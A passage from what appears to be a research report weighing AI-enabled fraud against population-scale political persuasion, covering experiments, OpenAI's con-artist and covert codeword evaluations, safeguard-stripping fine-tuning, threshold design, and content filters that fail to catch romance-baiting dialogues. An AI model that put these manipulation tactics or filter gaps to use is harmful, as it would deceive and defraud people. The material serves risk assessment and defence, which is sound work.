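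In the longest follow-up, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95% range of 0.4 to 3.3. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. If opinions kept only 40% of the effect each month, about 0.01% of it would remain after ten months. Most of the loss therefore seems to happen early, leaving a small part that lasts. A campaign's conversations would have the most effect shortly before the vote, and a test that measures only the immediate effect would overstate how much a conversation in January affects an election in November.

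### From opinions to actions

Elections depend on what people do, and a shift in people's opinions may not change how they act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 people in total, in which models asked people to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. The petitions covered subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

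How much a version of the chatbot changed opinions had almost no correlation with how many signatures it won (0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions). Fifteen points are too few to rule out a moderate link, since the 95% range runs from about −0.5 to 0.5. But the second experiment also found little connection, and there the instruction to argue with facts, one of the best at changing opinions, won the fewest signatures. Opinions moved mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, whereas signatures came mainly from people who already did.

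This matters for the threat model because a campaign can win by getting its own supporters to vote, without changing anyone's mind, and a test that measures only opinions would miss that. Effects on behavior may also fade, as effects on opinions do. In one experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, three times as much as professional canvassers did. When the researchers gave the same people a new bonus about four and a half months later, they found no effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

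### Do paid participants overstate the effect?

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part, usually for money, whereas a voter at home can ignore a chatbot. The experts Chen and colleagues consulted thought a video advertisement would keep about 14% of its experimental effect in ordinary life, but their individual answers ranged from 1% to 60%. If that range applied to a chatbot with a 10-point experimental effect, its effect in ordinary life would be between 0.1 and 6 points. Participants may also behave differently because they know what the experiment involves. Nature Asia points out that participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them.

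One reply to this objection is that participants in the 707-issue experiments could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, yet they stayed for seven on average. This suggests they were interested, although they had already set aside time for a survey. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also argue that people who were only telling researchers what they wanted to hear would be unlikely to keep doing so for months.

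An advertisement does less in ordinary life than in an experiment because many people don't watch it and some who watch don't care. These reasons are easy to tell apart in a conversation, because people who type seven replies have almost always read the messages. Lack of interest mostly reduces the number of people who talk to the chatbot, and the formula for exposure already accounts for that. An assessor who also cut the effect of each conversation to 14% would count much of that loss twice. Some discount is still necessary, since Chen and colleagues found from the transcripts that paid participants engaged more readily than people who came through advertisements on Meta.

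Data from real campaigns suggest that few people take up the offer of a conversation with an AI. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), Vector Political, a firm that runs AI texting for campaigns, had sent 2.5 million messages by July 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred messages. Ordinary campaign texts have a small but measurable effect. Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly* reports that they raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points in a randomised study of the 2018 midterms.

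A field experiment on persuasion would be better evidence than either argument, but the obvious design would need an impractically large sample. Suppose a firm texts half the voters on a list and not the other half. If 1% of those it texts have a conversation, and each conversation has a lasting effect of 5 points, the average effect on everyone texted is 0.05 points. Using the sample formula with the same assumptions as before, detecting that effect would take about two million people in each group, all of whom would have to answer a survey.

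The firm could instead wait until voters reply, then randomly give them either the persuasive chatbot or a neutral one. Everyone in the comparison would then have chosen to talk, and 1,270 people per group would again be enough to detect a two-point effect. Vector Political's 20,000 conversations would provide enough people if one in seven answered a later survey. The University of Virginia's *Testing Digital Interventions to Strengthen Electoral Trust* (2026) describes a plan for a randomised field experiment on WhatsApp during Brazil's October 2026 elections. The AI conversations are meant to reduce conspiracy beliefs among people who distrust electoral institutions, but researchers could use similar methods to measure harmful persuasion.

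### Beyond a single conversation

Many people talk to the same assistant every day, whereas these experiments mostly measure one conversation on each issue. Some participants came back for several sessions, but usually to discuss something else. If each monthly conversation adds 5 points, 40% of any effect lasts until the next month, and the effects add up, the total would level off at about 8 points (5 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 8.3). It would be smaller if people tired of hearing the same arguments and could be larger if they came to trust the assistant, but measuring a single conversation can't show which would happen.

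Participants also heard from only one side. In an election, a rival could respond with its own chatbot, and two equally persuasive chatbots might cancel each other out. The net effect would then depend on how much more persuasive one side's model is than the other's. That difference is smaller than the effect of one model alone, so measuring it requires a larger sample. Researchers could test this by having two models argue opposite positions with the same person, in random order.

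In all the experiments described here, someone told the model to persuade. An assistant with a slight slant might move people by only half a point, and detecting that shift would take about 20,300 people per group, according to the formula. Measuring how often a model favours one side in its ordinary answers would be much cheaper, but it would not show how much those answers change people's minds.

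Opinions also spread between people. A participant may repeat the chatbot's best argument to a spouse who never saw it, and a network of fake accounts may work by making a view look popular. An experiment that randomises individuals will miss these effects, so researchers would have to randomise whole towns. That would take more participants, because people in the same town tend to think alike and each extra person adds less information. With 100 people surveyed per town and 2% of the variation in opinion lying between towns, the test would need about three times as many people as one that randomises individuals. Researchers would also have to run a real campaign on residents who had never agreed to take part, which is the same ethical obstacle they face in studying fraud.

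## Checking whether the two hazards rest on one capability

A model that argues well about housing policy may also be good at deceiving someone into handing over their savings. If the two abilities always went together, an evaluator could measure one and infer the other. But almost all abilities improve as developers build better models, so persuasion and deception scores could rise together for the same reason chemistry and translation scores do. The two hazards share a capability in a useful sense only if a model that is unusually good at one, given its general ability, also tends to be unusually good at the other.

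### Which skills the hazards share

The threat models and experiments described so far point to six skills that might matter. The ratings below are partly a matter of judgement.

| Skill | Romance-baiting | Executive impersonation | Political persuasion by chatbot | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent dialogue | Essential | Essential, often in live speech | Essential | Yes |
| Command of facts | Minor: the cover story has to stay consistent | A few correct details about the company | Central | A little |
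| Rapport | Essential | Minor, because authority takes its place | Probably helps | Partly |
| Memory over weeks | Essential | Hardly needed | Hardly needed in one conversation, but useful to an assistant people use daily | A little |
| Posing as a known person | Rarely needed, because the scammer invents a persona | Essential | Not needed | No |
| Tailoring to the target | Needed to hold the target's interest | Essential: the right boss and a plausible deal | Adds less than one point | A little |

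Only fluent dialogue is clearly essential to all three, and models also need it for ordinary tasks such as tutoring a child or handling a complaint. Once every leading model is fluent enough, differences in how well they persuade or deceive must come from the other skills, where the hazards overlap much less.

For example, political chatbots tended to be most persuasive when they made many checkable claims. A romance scammer who made two dozen such claims in nine minutes would seem odd and would give the victim more to check. But the scammer must remember the name of the victim's daughter three weeks later, which a political chatbot in a single conversation never has to do.

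Romance-baiting and executive impersonation differ from each other about as much as either differs from political persuasion, so even a test of "targeted deception" may measure several capabilities.

### One model in politics, finance and health

Akbulut and colleagues tested the same model, Gemini 3 Pro, on political opinions and on decisions about money. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in total, with one study for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the United Kingdom, the United States and India). The policy task resembles population-scale persuasion. The finance task is the closest to investment fraud, although nobody was defrauded. Participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then chose whether to stake a small bonus on their plan. In the health task, they chose between two fictitious supplements.

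About a third of participants read one-sided information cards, about a third chatted with a model that had a covert goal and was instructed not to deceive, and about a third chatted with a model instructed to manipulate. The percentages below come from the published counts. "Switched sides" applies to people who initially disagreed with the model or cards, and "held their view more strongly" applies to those who initially agreed or were neutral.

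| Outcome | Subject | Cards | Covert goal only | Instructed to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides | Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| | Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| | Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Held their view more strongly | Public policy | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| | Finance | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| | Health | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Committed money | Public policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| | Finance | 52% | 60% | 62% |
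| | Health | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Compared with the cards, the model had its strongest effects in finance and its weakest in health. The lead in finance is partly due to weak cards, which strengthened the views of only 17% of readers, compared with 47% in public policy and 58% in health. Among people who talked to the model when it had manipulative instructions, the share whose views grew stronger was also lowest in finance.

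The model's effect on people's actions also differed by subject. In public policy, the model raised the share willing to sign a petition from 34% to about 40%, but the rise in donations could be due to chance. In finance, it significantly raised the share who staked their bonus, but not the share who asked to see a financial adviser.

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results in one subject did not predict results in another well, and they recommend testing a model in each area where people will use it. That is sensible advice for estimating the size of an effect, but their study doesn't settle whether the two hazards share a capability, because they tested only one model. A model can perform differently on two tasks that rely on the same capability. To find out, we would have to test many models on both targeted deception and population-scale persuasion and see whether the same models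 did best at both.

The experiments provide better evidence that a model can use more manipulative tactics without having more success. On public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative cue when it was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was not, yet none of the four outcomes differed significantly between the two conditions. Across all three subjects, the instruction to manipulate made a significant difference in only three of twelve comparisons. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in belief, while disparaging other groups was associated with more. An AI model counted the cues, and only for public policy. It judged about 95% of clear examples correctly but only 57% of difficult ones, so the exact rates are uncertain.

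The studies reveal little about societal effects. They used only text, did not test the model as a tool for writing someone else's campaign material, and left out romance and companionship, where trust is built over weeks. Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or America in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a link between persuasion and deception in one country might not hold in another.

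### True and false answers in the same quiz

A quiz can test truthful and deceptive persuasion with the same model, people and kind of question. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, recruited 1,242 people online. Of these, 888 took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers, and 354 acted as persuaders. Each quiz taker worked alone, with a human persuader, or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the persuader. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when they succeeded.

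People working alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Truthful advice raised this to 78.0% when it came from a human and 82.4% when it came from Claude. Deceptive advice lowered it to 62.4% when it came from a human and 55.1% when it came from Claude. Claude's truthful advice therefore changed accuracy about 1.6 times as much as human advice did, and its deceptive advice about 1.9 times as much.

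A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 gave less clear results. DeepSeek beat the human persuaders at deception, but its small lead in truthful persuasion could be due to chance. About 90% of quiz takers already followed truthful humans on these questions, so DeepSeek had little room to do better. The researchers also compared DeepSeek with people from the first study instead of assigning new participants to both human and AI persuaders.

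Claude's advantage over humans in arguing for both true and false answers is some of the best evidence for a shared capability. Its messages averaged about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for humans, and expressed more certainty. Liu and colleagues found that words such as "completely" and "totally" accounted for part of its lead, and a confident tone works whether or not the answer is true.

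However, truthful and deceptive persuasion diverged as the quiz went on. Agreement with Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while agreement with its right answers did not fall significantly. When quiz takers stayed confident of the correct answer despite Claude's argument, they trusted Claude less afterwards, and overall agreement fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. There was no such drop for human persuaders.

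This matters for romance-baiting, because the scammer has to go weeks without being caught in a lie. Real scammers can also show the victim a fake account with a fake profit, which Claude couldn't do. Quiz takers could check Claude's arguments against what they already knew. The experiment is therefore evidence of a shared ability to sound convincing for a few minutes, but it can't show that a model good at this can also keep up a false relationship.

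### How OpenAI's models ranked on three tests

Between December 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI published results for several models on tests of both argument and deception. The models are now far out of date, but the results show how hard it is to compare rankings.

In *ChangeMyView*, a model answered posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Human graders rated its replies against those of forum users. In *MakeMePay*, the model played a con artist trying to get money from GPT-4o, which played someone who had just received $100. In *MakeMeSay*, the model had to get GPT-4o to say a secret codeword without GPT-4o guessing the word. ChangeMyView is closest to political persuasion, and the two games are closer to targeted deception.

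The figures come from OpenAI's system cards for o1 (2024), o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5 (2025). Deep research is an agent that writes long, structured reports.

| Model | ChangeMyView, compared with humans | MakeMePay: conversations that ended in payment | MakeMePay: share of all the money | MakeMeSay: games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 80th–90th percentile | 27% | 4% | About 20% above GPT-4o |
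| o3-mini, before safety measures | 80th–90th percentile | 79% | 9% | 73% |
| Deep research | 80th–90th percentile | 36% | 21% | 24% |
| GPT-4.5 | Not published | 57% | Less than 21% | 72% |

All the models scored in the same narrow band on ChangeMyView, so the results can't show whether the model that argues best also deceives best.

Both deception games separated the models but ranked them differently. Deep research took the most money from GPT-4o but was the worst at getting it to say the codeword. The two MakeMePay scores also produced different rankings. GPT-4.5 received payments more often than deep research but less money overall, because its strategy was to ask for just two or three dollars. Before ranking these two models, an evaluator would have to decide whether taking many small payments shows more capability than taking a few large ones.

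General ability does not explain these results well either. The o1 and o3-mini cards suggest that more intelligent models did better at MakeMeSay. But GPT-4.5 won 72% of its games even though it scored below deep research on most of OpenAI's other safety tests. Deep research also did worse at MakeMeSay than the older GPT-4o.

OpenAI wrote in both February 2025 cards that it was reconsidering its approach because real-world persuasion also depends on personalisation, distribution and repeated exposure. Researchers still use the two games. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) treats them as tests of two distinct dimensions: taking resources and covertly steering what someone says.

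Another difficulty is that all the victims in these games were AI models. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), Gemini 3.1 was more persuasive than Kimi K2.6 against Gemma 4-31B but less persuasive against Claude Sonnet 4.6. *A Thousand Faces* (2026) reports that one persuader succeeded 37% of the time with the paper's simulated people and 89% to 100% of the time on three other benchmarks. If changing the simulated target can reverse the ranking of two models, rankings against GPT-4o are weak evidence of how models would rank against people.

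### Willingness to persuade

A model can also score badly because it refuses to try. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested this separately in a 2025 paper by Kowal, Timm and colleagues. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* asked models to persuade a simulated user of 600 claims in six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversies, conspiracy theories, undermining human control, and serious crimes. Another model judged only whether each reply attempted to persuade, not whether it succeeded.

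Most models attempted persuasion on nearly all the controversial and conspiratorial topics. They refused more often when the topic was a serious crime, though even the cautious Claude 4 Opus attempted persuasion in around 30% of the most ethically fraught cases. GPT-4o refused between 10% and 40% of the clearly harmful requests. After the researchers trained it on harmful examples to remove its safeguards, it refused almost none.

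Six months later, models' willingness to attempt harmful persuasion had moved in opposite directions at different companies. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found attempt rates near zero for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on clearly harmful topics, while Gemini 3 Pro attempted almost all of them. Gemini's rate was about 90% at its low reasoning setting and about 25% at its high one, a difference better explained by lower willingness than by lower ability to persuade.

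Refusals can therefore create a false link between the hazards or hide a real one. If a developer trains a model to refuse both fraud and political persuasion, the model will score badly on both, and a comparison with less restricted models will suggest a shared capability. If the developer blocks only fraud, a single underlying ability will look like two. To find out what models can do, an assessor has to test versions without these safeguards.

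### Tailoring in debates and in fraud

Tailoring a message to its target is the skill whose value seems to differ most between the hazards. It added little in the large political experiments, but Matz and colleagues (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion about tailoring in general. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), they used ChatGPT to match marketing, political and health messages to people's personality or political ideology, and the matched messages were significantly more influential, including on how much people were willing to pay or donate.

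Akbulut and colleagues suggest that differing definitions of personalisation explain part of this disagreement. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) lists several techniques called personalisation, such as signalling that a message is meant for the reader and matching its content to what drives the reader's behaviour. Results also depend on what the personalised AI is compared with. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) recounts an often-cited experiment in which GPT-4 with personal information had an 81.7% higher chance of raising people's agreement. According to *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), the comparison was with human debaters, so the figure combines the effect of tailoring with the effect of using an AI.

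In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), donation appeals written for the recipient's demographic group raised more money than generic appeals in one of two studies. Appeals written for the wrong group did worse than generic ones in both. Tailoring an argument probably has a small and unreliable benefit when the generic argument is already good.

Fraud often has to be tailored to be believed at all, whereas a political chatbot tailors an argument that would make sense to anyone. A scammer posing as a chief executive needs the clerk's name, the real chief executive's name and a plausible deal. A romance scammer needs to know that the target is widowed and likes sailing, because a partner who forgot such things would not be credible.

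The direct evidence on fraud supports this reasoning only weakly. In the German university study, the benefit of AI personalisation was uncertain, but the human expert's greater success suggests that the quality of the tailoring matters. If so, better research on its targets could make a model much more effective at fraud while barely improving its political persuasion.

### The case for one capability and the case against

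The best argument for a shared capability is that models became good at both tasks without being trained specifically for either. General-purpose models have beaten competitive debaters at changing opinions and briefly trained humans at winning trust. In the quiz, one model beat paid humans whether it argued for the truth or against it. A patient speaker who answers every point, never gets tired and sounds sure does well at both tasks. On this view, reading a person and choosing the right words is the hard part, and the skills that differ in the table are easy to add, since a developer can give a model memory or a voice in an afternoon.

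This argument is persuasive about how capable models are now, but weaker about how they differ from one another. AI can beat humans at two tasks without the same model being best at both. Computers beat people at chess and at arithmetic, but a program's chess rating doesn't predict how well it does arithmetic. The argument also relies on qualities, such as patience and fluency, that help a model in almost any conversation.

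The argument against a single shared capability is that models succeed at the two tasks in different ways. Political persuasion improves with more facts, while romance-baiting depends on trust and a consistent story. OpenAI's model rankings also changed from one game to the next, and tailoring appears to help much more in fraud than in political persuasion.

More direct evidence comes from *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026), which compared fifteen models on eight persuasion tests. Five tests involved rational persuasion and three involved manipulation. Agreement averaged 0.45 between tests of the same type but only 0.06 between tests of different types. The second figure is surprisingly low, because general ability should raise scores on both types.

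This is the closest anyone has come to a decisive result, but it is fragile. Eight tests allow only 56 choices of three, and the reported *p*-value of 0.036 is what we would get if two of the 56 produced a gap at least this large. The researchers also tried many other groupings, and correcting for this raised the *p*-value to 0.39. With only eight tests, even the largest possible gap could hardly have been significant after that correction. The division into rational and manipulative tasks also doesn't match the two hazards exactly, since a covert political campaign may manipulate people.

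On balance, the evidence suggests that both hazards depend on the ability to converse fluently and confidently. It also suggests, with much less certainty, that different skills determine which models do best at each. An evaluator can reasonably treat a large jump in one hazard as a warning about the other, but has no good grounds for clearing a model of both because it scored low on one.

### A test that could decide it

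A better test would be to score many models on both tasks and check whether the scores still correlate after controlling for general ability. Researchers would measure general ability with unrelated tests, such as mathematics and science questions. For each task, they would fit a line that predicts a model's score from its general ability, then record how far above or below the line each model falls. If the models that persuade better than predicted also deceive better than predicted, the two tasks share something beyond general ability.

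The scores below are invented to show the logic. The numbers in brackets show how far each score is above or below what general ability predicts. Versions A and B are two possible sets of results for the same deception test.

| Model | General ability | Political persuasion, in points | Deception success, version A | Deception success, version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 50 | 3 (−1) | 12% (+2) | 9% (−1) |
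| W | 60 | 8 (+2) | 14% (−1) | 17% (+2) |
| X | 70 | 8 (0) | 18% (−2) | 20% (0) |
| Y | 80 | 8 (−2) | 24% (−1) | 23% (−2) |
| Z | 90 | 13 (+1) | 32% (+2) | 31% (+1) |

A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores have a perfect positive linear relationship, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The raw scores for persuasion and deception have a correlation of 0.87 in version A and 0.96 in version B, so both correlations look like strong evidence that persuasion and deception rest on one capability.

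The numbers in brackets show how the two versions differ. In version A, multiplying each model's two differences and adding the results gives −2 − 2 + 0 + 2 + 2 = 0, so the remaining correlation is zero and general ability explains the whole link. In version B, the two sets of differences are identical, so the remaining correlation is 1. Model W ranks only fourth in general ability but is unusually good at both tasks, which is the pattern a shared capability would produce. Real results would fall between these two extremes.

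Five models are enough for an illustration, but a study needs more. Detecting a remaining correlation of 0.5 with 80% reliability takes about 30 models, and detecting one of 0.3 takes about 86. With fifteen models, researchers could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.7 or more. Several versions of one company's model provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models, because they share much of their training.

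The scores must also be precise, because removing general ability leaves only small differences, which random error can easily hide. Under the earlier assumptions about how much opinions vary, measuring political persuasion with a typical error of half a point would take about 1,300 people per model, or around 39,000 for thirty models. For deception, a typical error of two percentage points at a 20% success rate would take 400 people per model, or 12,000 in all. That is expensive, but the largest political study had more participants.

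Researchers would also need at least two tests of each hazard. If two deception tests rank the models differently, as MakeMePay and MakeMeSay did, a weak correlation between one of them and political persuasion is little evidence that the two hazards rest on different capabilities. The targets should be people instead of other models, and each model should be tested with several prompts and its safeguards off. Holding week-long conversations with 12,000 people is probably impractical, so researchers might run a short deception task on every model and a week-long one on a few, to check whether results on the short task predict results on the long one.

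A cheaper experiment would need only one model. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues improved a small model by selecting its most persuasive replies, and researchers could run the original and improved versions on a deception task. The two versions would have almost the same general ability, so if the improved one succeeded more often, that would be good evidence that at least part of the skill carries over to deception. The skill might transfer in only one direction, so researchers could then run the reverse experiment, selecting replies that build false trust and measuring political persuasion.

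## Setting thresholds and judging safeguards for each hazard

Whether or not one capability underlies both hazards, a developer has to decide how much ability is too much and which safeguards would be good enough once a model reaches that level. Both decisions depend on what counts as harm and how to measure it.

### Why the harms need different units

An assessor can add up the financial losses that individual fraud victims report, but can estimate the effect of population-scale persuasion only by comparing people who were exposed to a campaign with people who weren't. If a campaign shifts 3,600 people, nobody can name them, because some of the people who changed their minds would have done so anyway.

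Company misuse reports already use different units for targeted deception and population-scale persuasion. In its February 2026 report, OpenAI describes scams by their victims and dollars, and influence operations by how far their material spreads. There is no standard way to convert between these units. An assessor could value a changed mind at $48 to $74, the cost per supporter gained by a chatbot conversation campaign in experiments by Chen and colleagues, but that figure doesn't measure the harm done.

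People also disagree about whether a changed opinion is a harm at all, whereas a fake invoice clearly is one. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes fake American accounts that complained about data centres raising electricity prices and linked to legitimate news stories. The operators lied about who they were, but a reader who followed the link and came to oppose a data centre may have had good reasons. We can object to the false identity without counting that reader's opinion as a harm.

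The company that measures persuasion may also have a stake in the result. CyberScoop points out that OpenAI, which has sought money to build data centres, is not neutral in this debate. A persuasion threshold is therefore safer if it measures how much influence a model adds, without requiring the developer to decide which opinions are bad.

### A threshold for fraud

The earlier break-even condition contains a suitable measure for fraud, the cost of one successful deception:

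*K* = *c* / *p* + *h*

As before, *c* is the cost of one attempt, *p* its chance of success and *h* the cost of the final stage. A model reaches the threshold when *K* is no higher with the model than with a competent human running the same fraud. At that point a gang has a financial reason to replace its operators with the model.

In the invented romance-baiting example, *K* was $5,400 for a human operator, $7,900 for an expensive model and $900 for a cheap one. The two models were equally convincing, but only the cheap one crossed the threshold. The measure also works for executive impersonation. In the earlier example, the cloned voice cut *K* from $5 million to $1 million.

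Models have probably passed this threshold for phishing emails. In the German university study, the human expert would have had to work for roughly 62 cents an hour to match the AI's cost per click.

The cost comparison is less certain for romance-baiting. In the seven-day trust experiment, about ten people installed the AI's app and four installed the human's. If installing the app perfectly predicted paying a scammer, a conversation with the AI could cost two and a half times as much as one with a human, and the cost per victim would be the same. Insiders said trafficked labour was cheaper than using a model, but nobody has published by how much.

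The human cost in this comparison can change. If police raids doubled the cost of running a scam compound, a model could cross the threshold without changing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) avoids a similar problem by fixing its baselines. Its biological threshold compares the model's help with tools available in 2021, and its threshold for AI research uses researchers' output in 2024. A fraud threshold could likewise fix the cost of a human operator at a stated date, and the developer could update that figure openly.

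Models also get cheaper to run, so a model that is safe at release may cross the threshold later. A warning level at twice the human cost would give about a year's notice if the price of a conversation halved every year. Because small tests leave *p* uncertain, the developer should use the high end of the plausible range.

### A threshold for population-scale persuasion

Cost per supporter would be a poor threshold for persuasion, because most of the cost goes to getting people's attention. Chen and colleagues bought conversations through advertisements, at $3.68 each with AI. A nine-minute conversation with a human persuader paid $20 an hour would have cost about $6.63, so AI saves less than half, whereas in the romance-baiting example cheap AI cut the cost of a success by five-sixths.

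A better threshold compares the model's effect on people it has already reached with that of the best available human campaign. Each would have the same number of minutes with the same kind of people and could use any methods. The model reaches the threshold if its lasting effect is clearly larger. The comparison has to be with the best human campaign because outperforming a weak one would show very little.

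Current models have probably passed this threshold too, at least in written conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that AI beat elite debaters by 4.6 points and that, months later, it had kept a larger share of its effect than human persuaders had.

Equal exposure should mean equal time, because a campaign competes for people's time and has no reason to limit how much it writes. One objection is that AI lost its lead over coached debaters when researchers limited it to the debaters' message length and pace, which looks like a fairer contest. But that limit excludes AI's ability to write more in the same time, which is part of what it adds.

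A threshold that today's models already pass can't be the only trigger for strict safeguards. The developer also needs to estimate how many people a product could draw into persuasive conversations. Suppose AI wins two more lasting supporters per hundred people than the best human campaign does. That would mean 1,800 extra supporters among 90,000 people who chat with a lobby's bot, and 50,000 among 2.5 million users of a popular assistant. The same advantage could justify light safeguards for the lobby's bot and much stricter ones for the assistant.

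A slanted assistant needs a separate limit. A slant that moves opinion by half a point would be less persuasive than any decent human campaign, so a threshold based on such campaigns would never catch it, but it could still shift the views of thousands of people. The developer should limit the slant itself and tighten that limit as the number of users grows.

### Applying OpenAI's five criteria

Under its framework, OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI decided in April 2025 that persuasion did not fit these criteria, but did not go through them one by one. The verdicts below are therefore this report's own application of the criteria.

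| Criterion | Targeted deception | Population-scale persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible: a causal path leads to severe harm | Passes: many frauds could add up to it | Arguable: the path runs through a vote or a mass change in behaviour |
| Measurable: tests closely track the potential for that harm | Arguable: cost per success tracks it, but no ethical test of individuals includes a real payment | Fails for persuasiveness alone, because reach largely decides the harm |
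| Severe: a plausible threat model reaches the level of harm in the definition | Arguable: it depends on whether separate losses count together | Fails for a changed election in itself; arguable where people may die |
| Net new: impossible at that scale, at that cost or by that actor with the tools of 2021 | Arguable: the fraud is old, but cheap conversation is new | Arguable: propaganda is old, but cheap individual conversations are new |
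| Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can put it right | Passes for many single losses; fails for the total | Fails for most opinions, which fade; arguable for an election result |

How severe fraud appears depends on which figure an assessor uses. If "hundreds of billions" in OpenAI's definition means at least $200 billion, the $893 million in AI-related losses reported to the FBI for 2025 would have to grow about 224-fold to qualify. The Consumer Federation of America's estimate of $6.3 billion would have to grow about 32-fold. Its $148 billion estimate for all online scams and crimes also falls short, but at that rate Americans' losses would reach $200 billion in about sixteen months. The definition does not specify a period for counting losses or whether thousands of separate losses count as one harm.

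Counting fraud losses together makes the last criterion harder to meet. A victim who loses their savings feels the loss immediately and may never recover the money, but a $200 billion total would build up over months or years, giving banks and police time to respond. Better estimates of the losses would not solve this, because the assessor has to add them up for fraud to be severe enough but look at them individually for it to be sudden enough.

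The definition also covers grave injury. Gressel and colleagues describe thousands of trafficking victims trapped in scam compounds, where workers face threats of violence, and this might already meet the definition. However, the harm is hard to attribute to AI, because AI could replace forced labour as well as increase the number of people defrauded.

A single deception could also cause severe harm if the target controls something more dangerous than money. For example, an attacker might trick an engineer into giving access to a power grid. OpenAI's framework covers part of this risk under long-range autonomy, a category OpenAI is still researching. The category's definition includes successful social engineering when an attack requires it. In such cases, the severity depends mainly on what the attacker does with the access, so the cybersecurity threat model is a better guide than losses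 from scams.

Population-scale persuasion rates low on severity partly because the definition doesn't include political harm. If AI swung an election, the assessor could count only the deaths or economic damage that followed, and would have to show that the other candidate would have avoided them.

A campaign about public health could meet the definition more directly. If it led 500,000 people to refuse a vaccine during an epidemic, and refusal raised each person's risk of death by one in 250, it would cause 2,000 extra deaths, which is enough. With a 5-point effect on behaviour, the campaign would have to reach ten million people to cause that many refusals. A popular assistant might reach that many, but no campaign chatbot discussed so far has come close.

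Reach is also why persuasion fails the measurability test. In the earlier exposure table, the same persuasive effect produced results that differed by a factor of 250, depending on exposure. A persuasion score can therefore be very precise and still be a poor guide to the size of the harm. The score is more useful for fraud because a gang can usually buy more attempts.

A hazard that fails these criteria can still cause harm. OpenAI says its other safety measures address many risks below this level of severity. Americans reported more than $20 billion in cybercrime losses in a year, which is a good reason to have safeguards even if the AI-related part never qualifies as a catastrophe.

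### Where the safeguards act

| Hazard | Safeguard | Where it acts | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Refusals and content filters | The message | Openly fraudulent requests and threats | Friendly messages with a hidden purpose |
| Fraud | Account monitoring | The account over time | Gangs that also run their business through the model | Gangs that use models on their own machines |
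| Fraud | Disclosure that the speaker is an AI | The conversation | Automated conversations that pass as human | People who send a model's text as their own |
| Fraud | Call-backs to a known number | Between belief and payment | Imitations of a boss or relative | Invented lovers, whose only number belongs to the scammer |
| Fraud | Payment holds | The payment | Many kinds of fraud, with or without AI | Payments outside the bank's control, and victims who insist |
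| Persuasion | Limits on political use | The customer or the request | Campaigns that follow the provider's rules | Covert campaigns that disguise their purpose |
| Persuasion | Detection of coordinated accounts | The social network | Fake crowds | Open campaign chatbots and slanted assistants |
| Persuasion | Accuracy checks | The claim | False statements | True but one-sided arguments |
| Persuasion | Audits for slant | The assistant's answers | A consistent tilt to one side | Campaigns that use other channels |

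### Why filters miss romance-baiting

Gressel and colleagues tested three content filters that developers can add to their products: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API. They used GPT-4.1 to generate 250 romance-baiting dialogues, each covering seven days with 30 to 50 turns a day. The dialogues covered only first contact and trust-building, and human experts on these scams checked 40% of the dialogues. The researchers counted a dialogue as flagged if a filter flagged any message in it.

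| Type of dialogue | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI's filter | Google's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake tax demand | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Fake overpayment in online shopping | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

None of the filters correctly detected romance-baiting. The researchers inspected the few dialogues the filters flagged and found that every flag was a mistake. OpenAI's filter, for instance, classed an affectionate remark about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

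OpenAI's filter may have flagged the scam dialogues far more often than ordinary chats because they were longer. Each dialogue contained hundreds of messages, so a false alarm on about one message in 1,300 would be enough to flag 18.8% of them. The flags could therefore be mistakes even though the dialogues were scams.

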